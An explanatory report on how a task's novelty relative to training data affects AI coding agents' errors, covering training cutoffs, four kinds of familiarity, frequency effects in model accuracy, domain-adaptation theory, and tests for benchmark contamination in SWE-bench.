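# Task novelty and distance from training data as a source of error in AI agents

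## What makes a task familiar or new to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands, sees the results and tries again until it finishes or runs out of time. Researchers have measured agents most closely in software development, where their abilities are uneven, as they are elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, noted that leading systems still did worse in languages that are rare in their training data and struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. A person checking an agent's work might therefore look for mistakes where the task least resembles the training data. How well this works depends partly on how they define resemblance.

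### How a model is trained

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, adjusting the weights slightly when a prediction is wrong. Anything the model later recalls without looking it up comes from those weights.

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model family Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76% of them, academic documents almost 14%, and code from GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, about 7%, or 409 billion tokens. The developers chose these proportions, and within the code their final mix favours Python over Java.

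Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. The model can become familiar with new material at this stage too. Commercial developers describe their training data only in outline. In its model report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and adds that the mix may include data that users have explicitly allowed it to use. An outsider therefore usually cannot look up whether a model was trained on a given file, and even a company's private code might be in the training data if someone agreed to share it.

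### The training cutoff

Most developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say no material entered the model's main training data. A software library released after that date is new to the model, however popular it has since become. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released in September 2026, and a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A library version released in March 2026 would therefore predate the first model's cutoff but be new to the second.

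A single cutoff date doesn't fully describe how recent a model's knowledge is. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff was January 2025. Sources within one collection also end at different times. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular resource can end well before the reported date, partly because recent web crawls contain many old pages.

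*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured the effect by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and looking for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two such drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after the first and to 0.05 after the second, though part of the fall came from refusals to answer. The questions covered news, and a model could have gaps in its knowledge of politics but still know Python releases well. Models also can't be relied on to report their own cutoffs. Grok-4, for example, answered November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer declares.

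A model may also have trained on material published after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call cutoffs a guideline and not a guarantee, because the date may cover only pretraining, while post-training data came later. They treat the model's release date as the firm upper bound, so anything published after release cannot be in the weights, and anything published between the cutoff and release may or may not be. Material from well before the cutoff may be there, but the date alone does not prove it.

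### What an agent adds to its model

The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, but the agent does not have to rely on them alone. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Other writers call it a "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes this meaning from an older one, software that runs a set of tests. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, returns the tools' results, and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the model calls a tool, acts on the result, and repeats until some condition stops it.

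*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that changing the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. On one set of programming tasks cited in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. An error rate should therefore be read as a measure of the model and harness together.

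An agent can learn about a project that was not in its model's training data by reading the files and documentation and running the tests. Many projects now keep a file of instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md. Unfamiliarity should raise the risk of error only where the agent doesn't get the information it needs this way, for instance because it never looks. Pęzik and colleagues observe that models with access to search may fail to detect that a question depends on recent information. If a library function changed its arguments after the training cutoff, the model readily produces the old form, which looks correct, so nothing prompts the agent to check unless a test fails.

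### How a SWE-bench task works

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from tasks in one format. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem began as an issue, a user's bug report or feature request, which the project's maintainers later resolved by changing the code.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the human fix, and edits the files. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate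 is the share of tasks resolved. The human fix, or gold patch, is the reference solution, but the agent's code does not have to resemble it.

In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the collection and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on those 500 had reached 80.9%.

SWE-bench Verified grades code changes by running tests, which makes it easy to mark thousands of attempts as pass or fail. But Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that a change can pass the tests and still introduce a bug they don't cover. They also found that nearly half of the 500 problems come from one project, the web framework Django, so a score mostly measures performance on code the models have probably seen before. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February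 2026, citing faulty tests and contamination (models had already seen some of the solutions in training), and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Four kinds of familiarity

For example, in one of the Django problems, the function that checks a username and password queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The gold patch adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

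A company might have a private scheduler, written in ordinary Python, that starts jobs at set times. Its function for finding a job's owner queries the database even when the job has no owner. The fix is again two lines that return early. An engineer who knew both projects would need the same few minutes for either fix, but for a model the two can be quite different in difficulty.

*Task exposure* means that the model was trained on the exact task or its solution. The Django fix has been public for years, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing it from the task's number and a fragment of the issue. Nobody has published the scheduler fix.

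*Project familiarity* means that the model's training data included the codebase, its files and its conventions. Django's code and conventions appear widely on the public web. In the scheduler, the agent has to find out where the owner lookup is, whether a missing owner appears as an empty string or as Python's `None`, and what the rest of the program needs the lookup to return.

*Component familiarity* concerns the language, library or library version that a task uses. The two tasks are alike in this respect, since both need only common Python. They are also alike in *method familiarity*, which concerns whether the model's training covered the kind of solution required, whatever the surface details. An early return that guards against a missing value is one of the most common patterns in programming.

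The scheduler fix, then, is new as a task and new in project but familiar in component and method. To call it "novel" without saying in which respect would suggest a far greater distance from the training data than there is. Small changes to the example shift one kind of familiarity at a time:

| Task | Task exposure | Project | Component | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published Django fix | likely | familiar | familiar | familiar |
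| A Django bug that users first reported after the model's release | none | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| The scheduler fix | none | new | familiar | familiar |
| The scheduler fix, with a database library newer than the model | none | new | new | familiar |
| A scheduling problem for which no one has published a method | none | new | familiar | new |

The entries are simplified, since a project may appear in a model's training data once or ten thousand times. The categories also depend on the task. Django is the project when an agent is fixing Django itself, but a component when it is building a website with Django.

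### What novelty is not

Agents also fail because tasks are difficult, long, vague or short of context, and these troubles often turn up together with novelty.

A task's difficulty usually means how much skill or time a person needs to do it. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated that 39% of its fixes would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour. These estimates don't take training data into account. A famous hard theorem may be familiar to a model, while a trivial edit to an in-house file format is new to it. A person's familiarity with a project can still affect the ratings, though. Brand and Denain report that METR, an independent evaluator, had engineers carry out four of the "under 15 minutes" fixes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the projects.

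Length is easier to separate. Renaming a function in 200 Django files is long and entirely familiar, and it offers 200 chances to slip.

A vague task leaves open what would count as a solution. The 2024 screening flagged 38.3% of the original problems as too vague. In one of them, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user complains that a setting has no effect, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning whose exact wording is not in the issue. An agent that knows scikit-learn well would not produce that wording unless it had seen the fix, so task exposure can hide a defect in the task.

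Context is missing when the needed information exists but the agent cannot reach it. For example, the rule that jobs without an owner belong to the night operator might be on an internal page that the agent has no permission to open. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, distinguishes ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code from requirements that it could not reasonably infer from anything.

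One can often tell these causes apart by asking what would remove them. The company can hand over the internal page, answer a question about the requirements or split a long job into short ones, all without changing what the model saw in training. Difficulty is harder to separate from novelty, but if an engineer who knows the project well would also struggle, novelty is probably not the whole explanation. Private projects tend to combine unfamiliar code, loosely worded requests and unwritten rules, so when agents score lower on private tasks than on public ones (the public-private gap), researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is responsible.

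### Why judge novelty before reading the work

A reviewer who doesn't have time to read every change closely has to choose which ones to read. Some signs of novelty can guide that choice because they are visible in the task itself, while errors are found only by reading the changes. A reviewer who doesn't choose deliberately may also fall into what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

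An example with invented figures shows how knowing which tasks are unfamiliar to an agent could help a reviewer. Suppose an agent delivers 40 changes a week, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the reviewer has time to read 10 carefully. If 30% of the unfamiliar changes and 10% of the familiar ones contain an error, each group has three errors on average. Assuming that careful reading catches every error, reading the 10 unfamiliar changes would catch three of the six, while reading 10 at random would catch 1.5 on average. The other three errors would remain in the familiar changes. If both groups had the same error rate, choosing the unfamiliar changes would catch no more errors on average than choosing at random.

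The value of sorting tasks into familiar and new depends on how much the error rates of the two groups differ, and there is no reason to expect the same difference for all four kinds of familiarity (with the task, the project, the component and the method). An agent may be able to learn an unfamiliar project in minutes by reading its files, but those files won't contain a method that nobody has worked out. We therefore need to measure separately how well each kind of familiarity predicts error among tasks that are equally difficult, long, clear and well supplied with context.

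## Why training frequency should affect error rates

### What next-token prediction rewards

In theory, models should make more errors on unfamiliar work because of how pretraining scores them. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the text. Each occurrence of a pattern counts separately in that average, so if the model improved equally at predicting a pattern that occurs a million times and one that occurs ten times, the common pattern would lower the total loss 100,000 times as much.

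A network with unlimited capacity and training time could learn both common and rare patterns. Training adjusts a real network only a few times for a rare pattern, and later adjustments for other text may undo those changes, so its predictions there can stay poor with almost no effect on its average error. By this argument, errors should rise as frequency falls, but the size of the increase is unknown. The argument also applies only to what a model recalls from its weights, and an agent can look things up.

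*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) explains that pretraining favours predictable reasoning whether or not it is correct, while post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outcomes, favours reasoning that reaches the right answer. But reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained weights. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. The models' loss at the end of pretraining predicted well how they performed after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning builds on what models learn in pretraining, though the comparison is between models and doesn't show that rare positions stay harder than common ones.

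### The founding results, 2022 to 2023

The early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question in its tests. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these are the documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

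Human annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on the questions that had had many relevant documents, which makes it likely that the documents were a cause of the correct answers. The document counts were rough, since only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

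A model has to recall a fact like Dante's birthplace, but it could in principle work out the product of two numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested arithmetic on GPT-J-6B, whose training data is public. It compared problems whose first number was among the most frequent tenth in that data with those whose first number was among the least frequent tenth. After two worked examples, accuracy was higher for the frequent numbers by 77.6 percentage points in multiplication and 16.8 in addition. Even the "rare" numbers occurred on the order of millions of times. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Converting decades to years showed almost no gap once the model had seen a few examples, probably because the rule is just to append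 a zero. Frequency seems to matter less once a model has a rule that works for every number.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to whole tasks. They chose pairs of tasks that need the same skill but differ in how often they appear on the web. One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common in web text, with 13 common because online forums use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder than these, but it is rare.

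| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Apply a linear function | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | 7/5 *x* + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | descending | 80% | ascending (almost as common) | 82% |

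Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 lost accuracy when it had to sort words in reverse order but not when it had to sort numbers in reverse order, so reversal itself was not the difficulty. The cipher result also makes it harder to define a familiar method, because a person who can undo a shift of 1 knows the method for a shift of 2, but GPT-4 apparently had learned something narrower.

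McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model would do worse when the correct answer is itself an unlikely piece of text. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

A model that has learned a cipher imperfectly gives some probability to several decodings of a message, and then favours the most ordinary sentence among them. If it had learned the cipher perfectly, how ordinary the sentence was would make no difference, because only one decoding fits. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

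The equivalent in code is an error that looks conventional. Suppose the private scheduler marks a missing owner with an empty string. An agent that hasn't checked this might test for `None`, as much Python code does, and a reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones. They mostly used plain prompts, without asking for step-by-step work, and none of this evidence shows that models cannot do rare tasks.

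### What persists in newer models

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, often called thinking, before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests but returned on harder ones. For example, o1 was clearly better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more thinking tokens with second letters. Accuracy near 100% can therefore hide a difference in difficulty that would cause errors on a harder problem.

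On the cipher, o1 still did worse when the answer was improbable. Its accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

Some later models decode rare shifts almost as well as common ones. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on all 25 possible shifts. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, decoded 98.4% of the words, which leaves almost no room for a difference between common and rare shifts. GPT-4o decoded 79.5%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 0.8%. All the test words came from the most probable group, so the results don't show how well the models decode improbable words. Unfamiliar form also still matters on some other tasks. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 scored lower on small programs written in an unconventional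 form than on the standard form, even though it used more tokens on them. It still scored lower when given a larger token allowance.

For facts, the main problem in the largest models is now recall rather than storage. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and had it continue the passage or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. But Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall only 63.3% of the facts it had stored from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. Letting the model think before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

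Smaller models more often lack the fact altogether. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found that thinking raised the share of English facts known to Gemma-4-12B only from 10.0% to 11.7%, while about three quarters stayed unknown. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested obscure facts on which sources differ. Open models with under 10 billion weights recalled all the accounts 5.48% of the time on average, compared with 52.38% for the best open model with over a trillion.

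A subject's popularity only roughly predicts whether a model can recall a particular detail about it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), models' recognition of facts correlated strongly with Wikipedia page views (r = 0.774, on 78 questions), but models were much better at recognizing a prominent subject's name than its founding date. The study suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own in the training data. By the same logic, a model could handle most of a famous library correctly and still get one of its rarely used options wrong.

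Unfamiliarity can also lead to omissions more than to false statements. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of known facts about a subject that a model produced (coverage) and the share of its statements that were correct (accuracy). From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 24% to 39%, but its accuracy rose only from 76% to 79%. With DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose. A reviewer who checks only the statements GPT-5.4 makes would miss much of its weakness on obscure subjects.

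Results on reasoning and language are mixed. *Adam's Law* (2026) found that more common wording generally improved results in mathematics, translation, commonsense questions and tool use. *CommonWhy* (2026) compared questions about popular and obscure subjects that required the same commonsense reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same on both (68.51% and 67.93%). *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) found no significant correlation between the frequency of 41 linking words and how well models drew inferences from them, although most such words are common. Frequency seems to have its clearest effect when the model must recall something specific.

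### A ceiling on error under a change of domain

A separate body of theory asks what happens when a model meets data unlike its training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email (the source) and then used by someone else (the target). Setting aside the uncertainty that comes from finite samples, their main result for a classifier *h* is

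$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The term on the left is the target error, the share of the new user's emails that the filter gets wrong. The source error, ε<sub>S</sub>, is the share it gets wrong among emails of the kind it trained on.

The distance term, *d*, depends on which classifiers the learning method could have produced. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on source data and at some rate on target data, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. Two populations of email can therefore differ in many ways and still be close by this measure, if none of the classifiers is sensitive to the differences.

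The constant λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one available classifier could achieve. It is large when the two users disagree about what counts as spam, because then no single filter works well for both.

To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½*d* gives the right-hand side.

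The result is only an upper limit on the target error. If the source error were 5%, the distance term 30% and λ 4%, the target error could be at most 39%, but it might be 2%. A second target with a distance term of 10% would have an upper limit of 19%, but its actual error might still be higher than the first target's. The limit also applies to the average error over the whole target population, so a reviewer could not use it to choose which of 40 code changes to read.

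Nobody outside the developer can compute the bound for a commercial model, because estimating the source error and the distance requires samples of the training data. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain and a search over everything the network could have learned. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that write programs and gather information as they go. Even for ordinary image classifiers, *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) found that every bound tested was vacuous, meaning too loose to guarantee anything useful.

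The formula separates two kinds of problem that reviewers might otherwise confuse. Code that looks unusual increases the distance, while code that looks ordinary but requires an unusual response increases λ. The scheduler's empty string is an example of the second kind. If an agent reads the project's conventions first, its input changes and the conflict may disappear.

### The case against counting occurrences

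If a model has learned a general procedure, then the number of times a particular problem appeared in training shouldn't matter much. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They took 5 million documents from the pretraining data and estimated how much each had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. (The method approximates what would change if one retrained the model without the document.)

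For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for computing slopes, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. The models seem to have answered the mathematical questions by drawing on many demonstrations of a method rather than on a stored answer.

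Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so they might have missed rare but influential documents, though they give reasons to think this is unlikely. They left out the fine-tuning data and chose simple kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They also do not deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers. Their result is mainly a reason to count how often a model has seen the method, rather than the specific task, in training. For the scheduler fix, the model's familiarity with the method would matter more than its lack of exposure to the task.

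A model can also pick up a pattern from what it reads during the task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that a single example raised GPT-4o's accuracy at decoding Caesar (shift) ciphers from 66% to 90%. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying a relevant document made accuracy depend less on how often the fact had appeared in training, though some dependence remained. Models don't always use supplied information over what they remember. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), even stronger models lost accuracy when a table contradicted familiar facts.

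Undisclosed post-training data also makes it hard to tell how familiar a task is to a model. A developer can generate thousands of problems of a type that is rare on the web and reward the model for solving them. An outsider who counted web pages would then wrongly call the type unfamiliar to the model. Such training could be why o3-mini handles rare ciphers so well, or the model may just be better at reasoning. McCoy and colleagues could not settle the same question for o1 because, as they note, the details of its training are not public. Counts of web text are thus a weaker measure of distance from training data for today's models than for GPT-J or BLOOM, whose developers published the pretraining data.

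### How small differences grow over a long task

Even a small effect of familiarity on the error rate can matter, because an agent may take dozens of steps and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. As a hypothetical example, suppose a task has 50 steps, and an agent errs on 1% of steps in familiar work and 3% in unfamiliar work. If each step's outcome is independent of the others and every step must be right, the task succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, where *p* is the error rate per step.

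| Work | Errors left per step | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no feedback | 1% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar, no feedback | 3% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar, feedback repairs four fifths of errors | 0.6% | 74% |
| Familiar, feedback repairs four fifths of errors | 0.2% | 90% |

A difference of 2 percentage points in error rate per step between familiar and unfamiliar work becomes a difference of 39 points in success rate per task. But with good feedback, such as tests that catch most mistakes, the agent succeeds more often on unfamiliar work than it would on familiar work without feedback. If both kinds of work have the same feedback, the difference is still 16 points.

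Errors may be concentrated in a few tasks rather than independent across steps. If nine in ten unfamiliar tasks had no errors and the tenth had an error rate of 30% per step, the average would still be 3% per step, but about 90% of the tasks would succeed instead of 22%. Converting an average error rate per step into a task success rate therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

Errors within a task can also share a cause. An agent that misunderstands how the scheduler marks a missing owner may repeat the mistake in every file it edits, then write tests that pass because they contain the same misunderstanding. Such tests don't help the agent fix the mistake, and they may be most common in unfamiliar projects. If feedback repaired only half of the errors in the unfamiliar work, success would be 47% instead of 74%.

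Models also cannot be relied on to notice their own mistakes without outside information. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models changed their approach partway through in only about 6% of attempts. In its main set of attempts, which came from a small model, 2.57% of those with a change ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since models may change approach mainly on problems they are already failing, but they rarely led to a correct answer.

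## Tests of whether models have already seen benchmark tasks

Most published error rates for coding agents come from public benchmarks, whose tasks and solutions anyone can download, including the companies that collect training data. If a model has trained on the solution to a task, its success on that task is weak evidence of how often it will fail on a new one. A reviewer's own tasks are rarely public, so a benchmark score that depends on the model having seen the tasks overstates how reliable the agent will be for that reviewer.

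A developer can search its own training data for benchmark tasks, but outsiders have to infer from a model's output whether it has seen them. They usually withhold part of a task, such as the name of the file that contains the bug, and ask the model to supply it. Because a correct answer could come from memory or from a good guess, they also need to run the same test on similar tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen, to find out how often guessing works.

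### Overlap and membership tests

The most direct check is n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of *n* consecutive tokens that occur in both a benchmark solution and the training data. If a long run occurs in both, the model has probably seen the solution. The check misses reworded copies, and short runs match by chance because code is repetitive.

A tester without access to a model's training data can only search public code for copies of the tasks. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (a newer benchmark designed to resist contamination), found 12 tasks whose content overlapped with its index of code. For 234 tasks, or 32%, text from the gold patch (the reference solution) also appeared in public repositories other than the original. The audit stresses that these matches don't prove that a model trained on the solutions. Some copies may come from other researchers'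 evaluation projects, and the audit had no dates to show which copies existed before a given training cutoff.

Membership inference tests whether a model has seen a text by comparing its loss on that text, the quantity that pretraining lowers, with its loss on similar text known to be new. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But a standard loop or a common import also has a low loss, because any model trained on code can predict it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) point out in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that outsiders do not have this access for commercial models. They add that comparing the n-grams in a model's patch with those in the gold patch is unreliable too, since any correct fix will share some text with the gold patch.

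### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

Liang and colleagues designed tests that need only a model's answers. In the main test, the model was given a project's name and the text of an issue, and had to identify the file that needed changing without seeing the repository. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. The projects in SWE-bench Verified contain about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

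Of ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, o3 did best, naming the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, Liang and colleagues ran the same test on other SWE-bench tasks, on more recent issues from the same projects, and on issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas. The last two columns below are averages over all ten models, calculated from the values in their charts. The final column leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement.

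| Tasks | o3 | Ten models | Ten models, no paths in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from other popular projects | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The highest score on the other projects is 53% in the paper's text and 56% in its chart. Either figure is a large drop from SWE-bench Verified.

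Naming the right file is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular task. Project files tend to have descriptive names, which could explain much of the models' success. Someone who knows Django would look for a bug in username validation in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` without having read about that bug. Even in the private scheduler, a problem with finding a job's owner might well be in a file called `owner.py`. The models also named the right file for half of the newer issues, most of which users reported after SWE-bench was compiled.

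The excess of about 17 percentage points over the newer issues is better evidence. It grows to about 20 points when the issue text contains no paths, so the models weren't simply copying the answer from the prompt. But the excess could also arise without exposure, because projects add and move files. A model whose knowledge of Django's layout is two years old will do worse on this year's issues even if it has never seen an issue from either period.

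Liang and colleagues also conclude, with little support from their figures, that models are biased towards the twelve projects in SWE-bench. On newer issues, the models did no better on those twelve projects than on the other popular ones. All of these projects are well known, so the test can't show how much worse models would do on a project they had never seen.

### Rewriting a missing function

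In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted from a file every function that the gold patch changes. The model received the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the deleted functions, and had to write those functions in full. The score was the share of five-token runs in the model's code that also appear in the fixed version. Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

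A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so a model could score well by remembering the function as it was before the fix. This would show familiarity with the project but not exposure to the task. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues also compared the models' code with the unfixed version. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' code overlapped more with the fixed version, by about 3 to 6 percentage points, and the difference for OpenAI's models was generally under 2 points. On newer issues, the code of six of the eight models tested was closer to the unfixed version. These results are some evidence that models remember the fixes themselves, but the effect is much smaller than the main overlap figures suggest.

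Liang and colleagues also gave models only the lines of code just before each change and checked whether the model continued with the fixed code word for word. At least one part of the fix matched exactly in 11.7% of tasks for o3-mini and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. They report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how many matches were short, predictable lines a model could have produced without having seen them.

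Benchmark developers can also use the continuation test to choose which projects to include. For *DEVOPS-GYM*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to exclude Java and Go projects that models might already have seen.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the February 2026 audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized about the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 received a task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to prompt another model for information about the task. It could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the other model's answer for it to continue. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Because GPT-5 had been given the solution and might have given it away, another judge checked the strongest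 cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all recalled some tasks in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, produced Django's corrected pattern for valid usernames. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so the audit shows that exposure happened but not how common it was. The same procedure found rarer and weaker cases in SWE-Bench Pro.

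GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines added by the Django login fix but put them in the wrong place. The real fix puts them after the code that looks for the username under other field names, while GPT-5.2 put them before it. Its version would reject anyone whose login name arrives in a field called `email`, for example. OpenAI describes the output as the exact gold patch, though GPT-5.2 itself labeled the patch as approximate. The example shows that exposure to a task doesn't guarantee correct code, and that a partly recalled fix can look convincing.

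In another case, the hidden tests for a Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that it would implement it. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. If that is right, the model could have learned the name from public documentation without seeing the benchmark task or its patch. This makes it hard to separate exposure to a task from familiarity with the project.

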